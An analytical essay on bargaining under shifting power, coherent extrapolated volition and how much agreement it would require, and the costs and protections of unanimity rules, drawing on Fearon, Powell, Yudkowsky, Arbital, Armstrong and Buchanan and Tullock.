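In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill argues that new technology could make later reversals much less likely. Rulers have always died, and they could never fully control what the next generation would value. But if Stalin had been able to copy his mind in the 1950s, he could have filled the army, the police and the Politburo with copies of himself. A government might also give an advanced AI the goal of enforcing a constitution, and keep copies of the original AI to check that its successors had the same goal. If MacAskill is right, $L$ could become so large that people would refuse a useful project because it would slightly shift power later.

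The other side can offer something in return. Suppose the railway adds 5 percentage points to the chance of cities, with $L = 100$ again. The Agrarians gain 1 from better travel and lose 5 from the shift, so they are 4 worse off. If the Urbanists care just as much about the country's future, they are 6 better off. The Urbanists could pay the Agrarians 5, leaving both groups 1 better off than without the railway. They could also reduce the shift by paying for irrigation that keeps farmers in the villages or by guaranteeing rural districts a fixed number of seats in parliament. If these measures brought $\Delta$ down to half a percentage point, the Agrarians would accept the railway without payment.

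When both groups care equally about the outcome, one gains from the shift exactly what the other loses, so some amount of compensation would leave both better off with the railway. But the Urbanists need something to offer other than later power, and the Agrarians have to believe that any guarantees will last.

### Wanting the same thing

Immanuel Kant, in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), repeats a story about King Francis I of France, who said he wanted just what his brother Charles wanted. Charles was his rival, the emperor Charles V, and they both wanted Milan. Their wishes sound alike only because each man would say "I want to rule Milan." Francis most wanted a future in which he ruled Milan, and Charles would rank that future near the bottom.

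Control over later choices causes the same trouble. If the Agrarians' chance of settling the country's future rises by 10 percentage points, the Urbanists' chance falls by 10, and economic growth can't create more control to share. Land, money and seats in parliament help people build both villages and cities, so groups with opposite ends may compete for the same things. Moorhouse and MacAskill also imagine people who want to have more galaxy-sized art installations than a rival. Making both rivals richer would not help, because they can't both be ahead.

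Other useful goods are easier to share. A malaria treatment can cure an Agrarian without leaving any Urbanist sick. Many joint projects are partly shared and partly contested. For example, a railway that carries grain to everyone could also carry one side's soldiers in a civil war. So if everyone wants something, that is only weak evidence that they will agree to produce it. We also need to know whether one person's share leaves less for the others.

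### Promises the stronger side would break

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why rational leaders ever fight. War destroys things that both sides value, so there should be some peaceful deal that both would prefer to fighting. He gives two main reasons why they may not reach one. Each side may have private information about its strength or determination and a reason to exaggerate. Or they may have a commitment problem, where both would prefer a deal but at least one would later have a reason to break it.

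Extrapolated people would know the same facts, which would remove much of the first problem. The second problem can remain even when people understand each other's motives perfectly.

Fearon shows this with a model of two countries that divide a territory every year. In an example with invented numbers, the whole territory is worth 1 a year, and both countries value next year at 0.9 times this year, so owning it forever is worth 10. The rising country has a 40% chance of winning a war this year and an 80% chance in any later year. The winner takes the territory for good, and each side loses 1 from the fighting itself.

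A war now is worth $0.4 \times 10 - 1 = 3$ to the rising country and $0.6 \times 10 - 1 = 5$ to the declining one. A permanent split of 40% to 60% would be worth 4 and 6, so both would prefer it to war. But by next year, a war will be worth only $0.2 \times 10 - 1 = 1$ to the declining country. Its rival can then demand 90% of the territory every year, because the remaining 10% is also worth 1 in total. If the declining country keeps the peace, it can get at most all the territory this year and a tenth of it afterwards, which is worth $1 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.9$. Fighting now is worth 5, so it would rather fight.

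In general, if $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the rising country's chances of winning now and later, $\delta$ is the value of next year relative to this year, and $c_B$ is the declining country's cost of war, the declining country attacks when

$$\delta p_2 - p_1 > c_B(1 - \delta)^2.$$

With the numbers above, the declining country attacks if its rival's later chance of winning will be more than about 46%. It attacks to avoid the peace it would have to accept once its rival was stronger. Fearon points out that it may not fear a later attack.

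Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found a more general rule. The bargaining surplus is what the two sides could divide, minus what each could secure by fighting. In the example, this is $10 - 3 - 5 = 2$. Bargaining fails if, from one period to the next, one side's power grows by more than this surplus. The rising country could secure 3 by fighting now and 7 by fighting next year, which is worth 6.3 today, so its power grows by 3.3, more than the surplus of 2. The declining country would therefore fight even if it could make all the later offers. The comparison is much like $G > \Delta L$, where the gain from working together must outweigh the shift.

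A country can't consist entirely of villages and also entirely of cities, but Powell argues that two sides can still reach a deal over something they can't divide. They could draw lots with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses of fighting. But they may fail to agree, because the loser of the draw might fight anyway.

Powell also describes a more hopeful result from Fearon's *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996), which models two countries where each piece of land that one gives up makes its rival stronger. The two countries never fight if power changes smoothly with land, but they may fight if one piece, such as a mountain pass, would suddenly make the rival much stronger. Small concessions keep the peace in this model, but the weaker side may lose much of what it values through many of them.

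In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for defending Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more. Fearon thinks both sides wanted to avoid the war that followed. Before the First World War, German leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have gained from promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced the promise once Russia was stronger. Fearon argues only that this fear made war more likely in combination with other causes.

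The political scientists Debs and Monteiro question how often the commitment problem causes wars by itself. As Political Violence at a Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, a country has no reason to start building up its forces if its rivals can see the build-up and would attack before it finished. On this view, a military build-up can lead to war only if rivals are unsure about it. The argument is less reassuring when power shifts because of population or economic growth that nobody planned as a way to gain power.

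The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to a race to build AI far more capable than people. Its author thinks a country that built such an AI alone would, more likely than not, be able to overpower all the others. Nobody could then make that country keep its earlier promises, so its rivals might attack first, even if they would have been happy with a guaranteed share of the wealth. The author's estimate is a personal judgement, but the argument needs only a large enough chance of such an advantage.

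### People who would have to give up influence

A method of combining values can give people a reason to defect as soon as someone proposes it. Arbital describes a version of CEV that gives everyone alive equal weight, partly so that people won't fight over who controls the AI. In a comment on the page, the AI researcher Paul Christiano objected that equal weights would massively reduce the influence of many particular people, including almost every researcher, investor and regulator. He argued that if the aim is to avoid conflict, the natural approach is to give each person enough influence that they have no incentive to defect.

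Suppose an investor holds a millionth of the world's influence over AI, which is 8,000 times an equal share among eight billion people. If she thinks that twice the resources would always be twice as good, she gains from agreeing to equal shares only if the agreement makes the total more than 8,000 times larger than it would otherwise be. If she just wants a long and comfortable life, either share might be enough.

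Christiano accepted that rapid growth could remove the conflict for people who want ordinary happy lives. But many people care about what happens in the rest of the world and need resources to bring about what they want. People with ambitious plans for everyone, including generous plans, may therefore find equal weights hardest to accept.

He didn't claim that weights based on current influence would be clearly fairer. He compared the problem to that of a well-meaning person who becomes dictator of the world. The dictator could divide all resources equally or leave everything as it is, and people would justifiably object to either. Weights based on influence would also encourage people to seize more influence before anyone set the weights. The Arbital page responds partly by proposing a check that would let the project's contributors reject a result they found too horrible. The check might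 protect them from a disaster, but it wouldn't restore the influence they had given up.

### When to decide, and whether the decision is final

People can agree to divide some resources and still disagree about when. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that people who care about the distant future may save more, so their share of the world's wealth could grow. Suppose a patient group owns 10% of all wealth and its wealth grows by 3% a year, while everyone else's grows by 1%. The patient group will own about 44% after a century and 85% after two.

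If people bargain according to their wealth, the patient group will want to wait and everyone else will want to bargain now. Waiting may still have option value, because everyone could learn more about what they want. But waiting also shifts later power, as the railway does, and the people who would lose power may refuse to wait even if they know they could learn something.

They may also disagree about whether they could reverse a step. The Urbanists might point out that the country can tear up the railway whenever it likes. The Agrarians might answer that by then most voters will live in cities and want to keep it. Suppose again that the railway is worth 1 to the Agrarians and adds 5 percentage points to the chance of cities, which would cost them 1 a year until the country went back. They should accept the railway if the yearly chance of going back is above 5%. If the Urbanists put that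 chance at 10% and the Agrarians put it at 1%, the two groups will disagree about whether the Agrarians should accept, even though they agree about what the Agrarians value.

Better evidence could settle some of these disputes, but the word "irreversible" is also vague. *AGI and Lock-in*, by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, defines lock-in as a moment that greatly reduces uncertainty about how some feature of the world will turn out in the long run. MacAskill uses this definition in *Persistent Path-Dependence* and notes that there is no sharp line between lock-in and ordinary choices that affect what comes later. He also thinks that in some of the most important cases, the people in power could change course but never will. People who agree to avoid irreversible steps could therefore still disagree about which steps are irreversible.

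*Bootstrapping to viatopia* (MacAskill, 2025) uses the phrase "lock-in escape velocity" to describe how a short period of entrenched power can turn into a longer one. A government that can't lose power for ten years might spend those years finding ways to keep it for fifty. Someone who considered only the first ten years would think entrenching that government was much easier to reverse than it was.

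### What can hold an agreement together

People may accept a shift in power if they don't know whom it will favour. Suppose the railway is equally likely to raise or lower the chance of cities by 5 percentage points. The expected shift is zero, so both groups accept the railway for its ordinary benefits. This works only if the odds are close to even. If the Agrarians think there is a 60% chance that the railway will favour cities, they expect a shift of $0.6 \times 5 - 0.4 \times 5 = 1$ percentage point, which is enough to cancel a gain of 1 when $L = 100$. If each group thinks there is a 65% chance that the railway will favour the other, both will reject it, though at least one must be wrong about the odds.

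Repeated dealings can also help, as they do in moral trade, but only if the cheated person can still respond. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, though each would most like to shoot the other in the back. That they might otherwise meet for years doesn't help, because a dead man can't retaliate. A fork that permanently removes one side's power also leaves that side unable to retaliate.

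The prospect of a long relationship can even make agreement harder. Fearon's *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (1998) divides cooperation into two stages, bargaining over a deal and then enforcing it. Countries that care about the future have more reason to keep a deal, but also more reason to hold out for better terms, because the terms may last a long time. In the territory example, the declining country would keep the peace if both countries valued next year only half as much as this year.

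Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested a similar prediction in a laboratory, with real money at stake. Participants bargained over a resource while their relative strength changed, and either accepted an offer or started a costly lottery for the whole resource. Wasteful outcomes were more common when further rounds were more likely, especially once participants had experience with the game. The experiment supports Fearon's reasoning about incentives, though players in a short game had much less at stake than people deciding their society's lasting future.

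Enforceable contracts deal with the commitment problem more directly. If a court could make the rising country keep to the 40–60 split, neither country would have a reason to fight. Moorhouse and MacAskill think very capable AI might one day let rivals make contracts that neither side could break. MacAskill describes two countries that build a treaty into all their military and police AI systems, then check that the other has done the same. They would need a far better understanding of how those systems work than anyone has now, and they would have to finish the checks before either country became strong enough to ignore the other.

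A permanent contract would also force the Agrarians and the Urbanists to settle now how much of the country should become villages, before they had worked out what they wanted. A temporary treaty avoids this, but the weaker side needs it to last as long as the danger does. MacAskill notes that treaties enforced by AI need not be permanent. The two groups could agree only that, for the next thirty years, neither will use the railway to change the voting rules, and they could renew the promise before it expires.

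| | Agreement is likely to survive if | Agreement is likely to fail if |
|---|---|---|
| Later power | The action barely changes anyone's chances, or compensation restores them | One side loses more from the shift than it gains from the action ($\Delta L > G$) |
| Permanence | The losing side could realistically undo the result | The result is final, or the sides disagree about whether it is |
| What people want | One person can have it without leaving less for others | Each person wants control for themselves |
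| Who will gain | Nobody can predict it | One side expects to lose |
| Promises | Someone can enforce them, or a side that is cheated can still respond | The stronger side can break them safely |
| Timing | Power stays about the same while people wait | Waiting makes one side stronger |

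## How much agreement coherent extrapolated volition requires

Readers often assume that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) needs everyone's extrapolated values to converge. If it did, an AI that followed it might never find anything to do. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on building AI that helps people flourish, distinguishes its approach from CEV partly by not assuming that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint. In *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), Leibo and others find a similar convergence in a story from Yudkowsky's essay.

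The story is about al-Qaeda programmers who are building a superintelligent AI and are careful enough to fear that their own mistakes could ruin the future of Islam. They ask what advice they would give an atheist American Jew who was building one, and decide to follow it themselves. He would never agree to extrapolate only Muslims, so they would tell him to extrapolate everybody. The two sides agree only on this procedure, though Leibo and others read the story as two sides discovering that they share a single extrapolated volition. The programmers expect the procedure to end with everyone accepting Islam, which Yudkowsky clearly doubts. He says he doesn't know whether such careful projects would have anything to fight over, and suggests that while they didn't know, they could agree not to care.

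Sarma thinks CEV needs only a set of outcomes that everyone finds satisfactory within the limits of available resources, and he warned against imagining that it would require or produce complete agreement on every issue. Yudkowsky's rule requires even less agreement, because enough people who cared enough could get their way while others remained dissatisfied.

### Numbers, strength and clarity

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated wishes, when those wishes are clear and predictable on the matter and there is no strong disagreement against them. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or hold a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled disagreement counts for less.

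In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%, so coherence is not a majority vote. He thinks it should be easier to counter coherence than to create it. The 10% can block what the 60% want, but this doesn't entitle them to carry out a plan of their own.

Some wishes also combine better than others. If two peoples hate each other, each opposes the harm the other wishes on it, so their wishes cancel out. Yudkowsky contrasts this with Gandhi and Martin Luther King, whose wishes add up because they loved everyone.

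Under coherent extrapolated volition, an AI needs less agreement among people to rule out a narrow range of futures than to steer humanity into one. Suppose there are a thousand possible futures. Ruling out one leaves people 999 to choose from, while steering them into one leaves them no choice. If the AI has misjudged what people want, wrongly steering them into one future will usually be far worse than wrongly ruling one out.

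Distance, muddle and spread also weaken prohibitions more slowly than they weaken instructions to act. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our unimaginably distant future selves would place a huge value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He thinks this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but is probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist. If the prediction is wrong, keeping a few cheesecakes will have done very little harm. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict at all, the AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down safely, rather than guess.

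This standard is looser than the three grades of agreement on action defined earlier, all of which require everyone to prefer the same thing. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an AI could act on a measure that most people strongly wanted and a few mildly disliked, even though the measure would not be a common improvement.

### Extinction, a disputed practice and a final society

Preventing human extinction is the easiest case for the rule. Nearly everyone would object to extinction, most of them strongly, and they wouldn't need much education to see why. A few people might welcome it, but their preference would have to be enormously strong to outweigh everyone else's. The agreement required would still depend on the AI's method. Stopping a dangerous asteroid without changing anything else would require much less agreement than putting the whole world under permanent surveillance, which would also steer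 humanity into a particular kind of society. People could agree about the danger and still object strongly to that.

The second case is abolishing a practice that people disagree about, such as killing animals for food. Arbital argues that vegans shouldn't need to seize control of CEV to protect animals. Most people would probably gain little from hurting animals in a world with superintelligent AI (which could presumably supply meat without them), so even a small group strongly opposed to it should be able to prevent it. Yudkowsky wanted extrapolation to reach far enough to identify common practices that people would later regard as crimes, as they now regard slavery. His suggested examples ranged from keeping chimpanzees in cages to sending children to school. Because the rule gives more weight to distant warnings than to distant recommendations, it could favour abolishing a practice that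 few people object to today.

That argument depends on the practice not mattering much to its defenders. If some of them belonged to a religion that required animal sacrifice, and their belief survived extrapolation, they might oppose abolition as strongly and clearly as the vegans supported it. The two sides' wishes would then not cohere. Arbital's advice is that the AI should leave such matters alone, so the sacrifices would continue. In a country where animal sacrifice was already illegal, the same advice would keep it illegal.

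The rule is least likely to support choosing one final form of society. Suppose that 80% of people, after long reflection, would want their country to become cities forever and 20% would want villages. The majority wants to steer everyone into a narrow range of futures, the prediction is distant, and the minority has a strong and clear objection. The AI should therefore leave the choice open. It might even have to stop either group from making the choice permanent on its own, since many people would strongly want to prevent either outcome.

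### Whether the rule is well defined

Yudkowsky gives no formula for weighing strength against numbers, and plausible formulas disagree. As a simple attempt, let $s_i$ be the strength of person $i$'s preference and $c_i$ its clarity, from 0 to 1. The coherence of a proposal could then be

$$C = \sum_{\text{for}} s_i c_i - k \sum_{\text{against}} s_i c_i,$$

where $k$ is greater than 1 if opposition counts for more than support. The proposal goes ahead if $C$ is above zero.

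Suppose 60 people out of a hundred have a minor preference for the proposal, with strength 1 and clarity 0.5, so together they contribute 30. Ten others are clearly and strongly against it, and their opposition is multiplied by a factor $k$ of at least 1. If a strong preference counts five times as much as a minor one, the opponents contribute at least 50 and block the proposal. If it counts only twice as much, they contribute 20 when $k = 1$, and the proposal goes ahead. When $k = 2$, they contribute 40 and block it. In general, the opponents succeed when $ks > 3$, where $s$ is the strength of their preference. The essay doesn't specify $k$ or $s$, and a different formula could also be reasonable.

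The weighing also requires comparisons between people, which the three grades of agreement avoided. Someone who feels passionately about everything would have more influence than someone with a calm temperament. One remedy is to give each person the same limited amount of influence, so that a passionate person has to choose which decisions to use it on. Arbital refers to a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom in which delegates representing ethical theories bargain in a parliament, and can use much of their influence on a decision that matters a great deal under their theory. But Thomas Cederborg pointed out that such bargaining can go disastrously wrong if it starts from the wrong negotiation baseline.

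The distinction between steering and preventing is unclear too. An opponent of animal sacrifice would say that abolition prevents a harm, while a believer would say that abolition steers everyone into a narrow range of futures in which nobody can practise the religion. Both descriptions are accurate, but the rule requires more agreement under the second.

We could try to settle how much agreement an action requires by measuring the share of possible futures it rules out, but the answer would depend on how we measured that share. Yudkowsky thought badly designed AI was on course to destroy humanity. Suppose extinction has a 90% probability if nobody intervenes. Measured by probability, preventing it means steering humanity into the remaining 10% of futures, which should require a great deal of consensus. If we instead count the different kinds of future people could have, extinction is one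 narrow kind, so preventing it should require little. So many people would oppose extinction that an AI following coherent extrapolated volition could probably act on either measure, but in a closer dispute, the choice of measure could determine whether it could act.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel had to make many such choices when he tried to specify an alternative to CEV in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010), including how to average people's goals and how much weight to give to consistency. He strongly suspected that a precise version of CEV would involve just as many. Even one person's extrapolation could depend on these choices. For example, Fred might become several different people, and two ways of averaging those people could give different answers about whether he really wants to marry his girlfriend Susie.

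### Changing the rule

Yudkowsky had doubts about his rule before he finished the essay. He realised he had been designing both the program the AI would start with, which he calls the initial dynamic, and a pleasant world for people to live in afterwards. The initial dynamic only has to work well enough to determine what humanity would like to replace it with, which might be an improved CEV, a constitution or something else.

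A rule that demands broad agreement could prevent people from replacing it. Suppose the AI needs 95% agreement before it makes any large change, and 90% of people would prefer a better rule. They can't adopt it, because adopting it is itself a large change. Yudkowsky worried that his rules might require "unrealistic unanimity" before people could move to better ones. He wanted to require compromise over ordinary rules but not over the rules for making rules, because a requirement to compromise is almost impossible to remove if removing it also takes compromise. He therefore moved his rules about coherence out of the initial dynamic, unless they could work there without blocking such changes. He still thought they might suit the world that people chose later.

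Yudkowsky suggests that a "sufficiently strong win" should be enough to rewrite the initial dynamic, but he doesn't say how strong. Elsewhere in the essay, he suggests that a confident prediction of about 80% agreement might be enough for the AI to write its successor. If 80% were enough, the 95% rule would protect very few people, because a group of 80% could first vote to replace it with majority rule and then do whatever the old rule had stopped them from doing.

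### A cruel majority

Yudkowsky used the same 20% when he considered what might go wrong, imagining that only that share of people care about kindness, even after extrapolation. The other 80% could adopt a rule that people may do anything they like with their own computers, including creating innocent conscious beings and torturing them. Apart from offending the 20%, the rule would not harm anyone whose wishes the AI was extrapolating. The majority might also exclude the 20% from later decisions. He called this a real possibility.

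Yudkowsky refused to add a bill of rights to the initial dynamic. He thought that if he wrote down ten rights, he would get at least three wrong, and that a programmer who decided such things for everyone would be taking over the world. He guessed that extrapolated humanity would put a bill of rights into the successor.

Yudkowsky was willing to let the programmers refuse to run the AI at all. They might appoint a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. He wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." If the answer was no, the programmers could try another reasonable way of working out what humanity wants, but he would allow them about three attempts. Choosing between three results gives them $\log_2 3$, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the future. Choosing between sixteen would give them 4 bits,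 and he thought anyone who needed that many attempts was incompetent.

The judge would have a hard time telling moral progress from a bad outcome. Yudkowsky pointed out that most American abolitionists in 1800 would have been disgusted by interracial marriage, and might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led to that. A judge from 1800 might therefore have rejected the America of 2000 because of an improvement. Yudkowsky expected any good future to contain something that would horrify people today. But a judge who approved every horrifying outcome because it might be moral progress would serve no purpose. He left open whether the AI would need a judge.

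Arbital later proposed a more elaborate safeguard for a case in which 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily keep artificial people as slaves. Weighing preferences by strength doesn't help here, because the would-be slave owners want this enough to outweigh the minority's strong objection. The people who contributed to building the AI would then have no good reason to hand control to everyone else.

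1. The AI extrapolates everyone on Earth and works out what it would do as a result.
2. It separately extrapolates the contributors, weighted by how much they contributed, and they vote yes or no on that result. If they vote yes, the AI goes ahead.
3. If they vote no, the AI extrapolates everyone again but leaves out whatever parts of people would ignore everyone else's wishes and welfare if they had unchecked power. The contributors vote on this fallback.
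4. If they reject the fallback as well, the AI shuts down safely and people think again.

The contributors can't propose amendments. When the AI extrapolates their volitions, it also removes any thought of holding out for the fallback, so that they reject the first result only if they find it too horrible in itself. Arbital defends the fallback as a kind of poetic justice, because the parts of people it leaves out would have done the same to others.

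The contributors who vote have themselves been extrapolated, so they are less likely than a judge from the present to reject a good future because it is unfamiliar. But a faulty method of extrapolation could corrupt their judgement along with everyone else's, and they might approve a terrible result. A living judge could catch that mistake, and Arbital also discusses letting one living person look at the result and stop the AI. The fallback has a further difficulty, since many people would care only about their families or their country if they had unchecked power. Arbital doesn't say how much of such people's volitions the AI should leave out.

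All these checks can stop a bad outcome more easily than they can produce a good one. They also require more agreement, because whatever extrapolated humanity agrees on then needs approval from the judge or the contributors.

### Combining before extrapolating

Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI safety, argues in *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation* that extrapolating people's values further makes coherence harder. He compares a fundamentalist Christian, a utilitarian, a Marxist and a libertarian. We can infer almost nothing from their ideologies about whether they are polite to their neighbours, but more about how they vote and give to charity, and most about how they would redesign the universe if they had complete power. Armstrong thinks one person's paradise would almost always be hell for the others. Extrapolation would give more weight to these ideals, because it would make us more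 the people we wish we were. He suggests first constructing a coherent volition out of people's present values, and only then extrapolating it.

Yudkowsky expected extrapolation to help people agree, because they often disagree about facts or haven't thought of a better solution. That could be true of some disagreements but not others. Suppose Clara wants to flood a valley because she thinks its plants are useless, while Dev wants to keep it because he knows that one of them cures a disease. If an AI combines their present wishes, it gives weight to Clara's mistake and might flood half the valley. If it tells Clara about the cure first, they will both want to keep the whole valley. But if Clara and Dev already know the facts and want different things from a perfect world, more reflection could move them further apart.

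Coherence might therefore increase over a short extrapolation, as people correct their mistakes, and decrease over a longer one. Yudkowsky allows for something like this by letting the AI choose how far to extrapolate. It would look for a point where people's medium-distance wishes cohere and don't conflict with warnings from longer extrapolations. If that failed, it could try one other order of evaluation, and if that also failed, it should conclude that humanity doesn't want anything coherent. He limits the search because a program that tried enough definitions of what people want would eventually find agreement by luck.

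One commenter on Armstrong's post argued that a proper extrapolation would make people anticipate what living in their ideal world would be like, which would remove much of the difference between their slogans and their everyday choices. A Marxist and a libertarian, for example, might both reject their own utopias after imagining a week in them. Another commenter pointed out that people behave alike partly because of social pressure, so their good manners are weak evidence of similar values. If so, an AI that combined present values might find less agreement than Armstrong expected.

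Goertzel's coherent aggregated volition stays closer to people's present values than Armstrong's suggestion does. It looks for a single set of goals and beliefs that is consistent, simple, supported by evidence and as similar as possible, on average, to the sets people actually hold. This set would then evolve along with humanity. Goertzel thought most people would resent an AI that overruled them in the name of what they really wanted. He had also found, in experiments with a reasoning program, that repairing inconsistent beliefs one at a time sometimes produced a set very different from the original, even when there was a consistent set much more like it. Extrapolation might go wrong in a similar way. He accepted that his method would probably preserve more of humanity's bad qualities than CEV would. In a society where most people approved of slavery, for example, it would start from values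 largely in favour of slavery.

Armstrong's version would correct such values later, but it's unclear what extrapolating a combined volition would mean. A person can read a book, talk to a former slave and feel ashamed, but a compromise between eight billion people has no single set of experiences or standards by which to revise it. Someone would have to decide how a new argument should change it.

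Armstrong's examples are also about ideal worlds, and people with incompatible ideals can still prefer the same first step. His point still matters for action because reflection could lead a group to value its favoured future even more highly relative to its rival's. The group would then accept only a smaller loss of later power in return for stopping an epidemic. Extrapolated people might therefore agree on fewer measures than people do now, mainly those that barely affect any group's later power.

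### Limited help and final values

An AI following CEV has a reason to take any present actions that people agree on, even if their values never converge. It could cure a disease or prevent a war without deciding what the world should be like in the long run. But people who agree on the cure may want it for the sake of opposite futures, so their agreement doesn't give the AI authority to choose between a future of villages and a future of cities.

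Writing the AI's successor is much closer to choosing between those futures, because whoever writes it decides who will hold power later and by what rules. People who would all accept help in an emergency could have strong reasons to oppose one another over its design, and the disagreement would be worse if nobody could replace the successor.

This problem is harder to avoid on Arbital's recommended timetable, which reserves CEV for a later project, after people have used a more limited AI to escape the immediate danger. By then, the limited AI would have dealt with the emergency people were most likely to agree on. CEV could still help with hunger and disease, but more of the decisions left to it would concern the long-run future, where it has the least permission to act under its rule.

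## What unanimity rules protect and what they cost

Yudkowsky's rule for CEV requires more agreement for some actions than for others. A simpler way to stop one group from imposing its future on another would be a unanimity rule, which gives everyone a veto over what they do collectively. This rule is easy to confuse with the Pareto principle, which is much weaker. The Pareto principle requires a group to follow its members' preferences whenever they all prefer the same thing, but leaves open what to do when they disagree.

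Majority voting satisfies the Pareto principle if people vote sincerely, because an option that everyone prefers to another will beat it. But it breaks the unanimity rule whenever someone is outvoted. A unanimity rule can lead a group to violate the Pareto principle. Suppose ten farmers would all rather have a canal than not, but each refuses to sign until the others offer a bigger share of the water. They may end up without a canal that all of them want. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, warns against treating every unanimous vote as a shared preference. Everyone might vote for the same presidential candidate for tactical reasons, even if some of them prefer another candidate.

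### Protection and the cost of deciding

James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analyzed the costs of a veto in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they imagine a person choosing how many members of a group must agree before it acts. The person expects two kinds of cost, one of which is external costs, which come from decisions that others make against the person's wishes. For example, if any resident could order repairs to their own street at the town's expense, residents would order far too many and everyone would have to pay. External costs fall as more people have to agree and reach zero under unanimity, because nobody willingly accepts a cost they could veto.

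Decision costs are the time and effort people spend reaching agreement. If a group needs only half its members to agree and one of them demands too much, the others can turn to somebody else. When nearly everyone must agree, there is nobody else to turn to, so a member can gain by being stubborn. Buchanan and Tullock thought that in a large group the cost of bargaining might approach infinity, if one counts the good agreements that people never reach.

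A formula with invented numbers shows how the two costs interact. Let $k$ be the share of the group that must agree, and let $E$ be the external cost a person would expect if anyone could act alone. Suppose the total cost is

$$E(1-k) + \frac{5k}{1-k}.$$

The second term is the decision cost, which grows without limit as $k$ approaches 1. The total is lowest when $k = 1 - \sqrt{5/E}$.

| External cost if anyone could act alone ($E$) | Best share to require |
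|---|---|
| 20 | 50% |
| 100 | 78% |
| 1,000 | 93% |
| 10,000 | 98% |

The best rule gets closer to unanimity as other people's decisions become more dangerous, but never reaches it. Buchanan and Tullock likewise favoured different rules for different decisions. They thought people would want near-unanimity before a group could take away their property or other basic rights, but would accept less for ordinary public services. They add in *The Costs of Decision-Making* that dictatorship would be the most efficient rule if decision costs were all that mattered.

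In another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, Buchanan and Tullock argue that people could agree unanimously to a constitution that lets a majority decide. Each person would expect to lose some votes and win others, and to gain overall by not haggling over every one. The argument relies on there being many decisions, with nobody knowing beforehand which side they will be on. A group that expects to lose every vote doesn't have this reason to agree. People facing one decision that would lock in humanity's future might still accept the odds beforehand, but the losers could not make up their loss in later votes.

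### Majority rule on average

The political scientist Douglas Rae took up the same problem in *Decision-Rules and Individual Values in Constitutional Choice* (1969), but left out the effort of bargaining. He asked how many people must agree before a community imposes a policy. He considered someone who doesn't know which proposals will come up, and who wants the group to adopt policies they support and reject ones they oppose as often as possible. If everyone is equally likely to support or oppose each proposal, the best rule is a simple majority. *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* (Taylor 1969) proved that no other rule does as well.

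A committee of five shows the pattern. Suppose each member independently has an even chance of favouring any proposal.

| Votes needed to pass | Chance that a given member gets the result they want |
|---|---|
| 1 | 53.1% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 68.8% |
| 4 | 62.5% |
| 5 | 53.1% |

In a group of five, raising the requirement from three votes to four matters only when exactly three members are in favour. The policy then fails, so three people lose and two gain. Unanimity does no better than letting any one member act for everyone, because blocking a policy that someone wants counts as much as imposing one that someone opposes.

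That is the assumption that a defender of vetoes would reject. Suppose a policy hurts each opponent $w$ times as much as it helps each supporter. The total gain then exceeds the total loss only if the share of people in favour is greater than

$$\frac{w}{1+w}.$$

This gives a simple majority if $w$ is 1, an 80% threshold if $w$ is 4, and a 99% threshold if $w$ is 99. A two-thirds rule fits policies that hurt opponents twice as much as they help supporters, provided everybody votes. When voting is voluntary and takes effort, people who care more are more likely to vote, which already gives their wishes extra weight. *Majority Rule and Utilitarian Welfare* finds that in large elections of this kind, a two-thirds rule gives opponents' preferences four times as much weight as supporters', while majority rule weighs the two sides equally.

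Rae's result also depends on how people's preferences are related. Schmitz and Tröger (2010), in *The (Sub-)Optimality of the Majority Rule*, find that majority rule gives people the highest expected utility in many settings, but that other rules can be better for everyone if preferences are correlated.

### How a veto favours the default

Suppose 500 people each have a 99% chance of accepting a proposal, independently of one another. The chance that all of them accept is

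$$0.99^{500} \approx 0.0066,$$

or about 0.7%. If the rule required only 98% of them to accept, the proposal would pass about 99% of the time. With eight billion people, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objected would be about 0.03%.

People don't decide independently. If all 500 would accept or reject the proposal for the same reason, the chance of unanimity could be as high as 99%. Extrapolation would also remove objections that come from misunderstanding the proposal, but not those from people whose values are opposed to it, and a large enough population will probably include at least one such person.

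Under a unanimity rule, each person's veto protects them from what the group might do, but not from what will happen if it does nothing. One person could stop the Agrarians and the Urbanists from fighting their epidemic, and the people who died of it could not have used their own vetoes to prevent that.

The default also affects who pays for an agreement. Buchanan and Tullock give the example of a factory whose smoke dirties nearby homes. They suggest a scheme that everyone could accept, taxing the homeowners to compensate the factory's owners for installing smoke-reducing equipment. Suppose the smoke does 100 worth of damage and the equipment costs 60. If the factory may pollute until everyone agrees otherwise, the homeowners have to pay at least 60. If it needs their consent to pollute, the owners will pay the 60 themselves, because buying consent would cost them at least 100. Either way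 the air ends up clean, but the homeowners are at least 60 worse off when pollution is the default.

Minorities that suffer under an existing law are in the homeowners' position. If 20% of the population want to repeal it, they need slightly more than another 30% to join them under majority rule, but under unanimity they need everyone, including the people who profit from the law. So a veto protects minorities who are content with the present arrangement but makes it harder for other minorities to change it.

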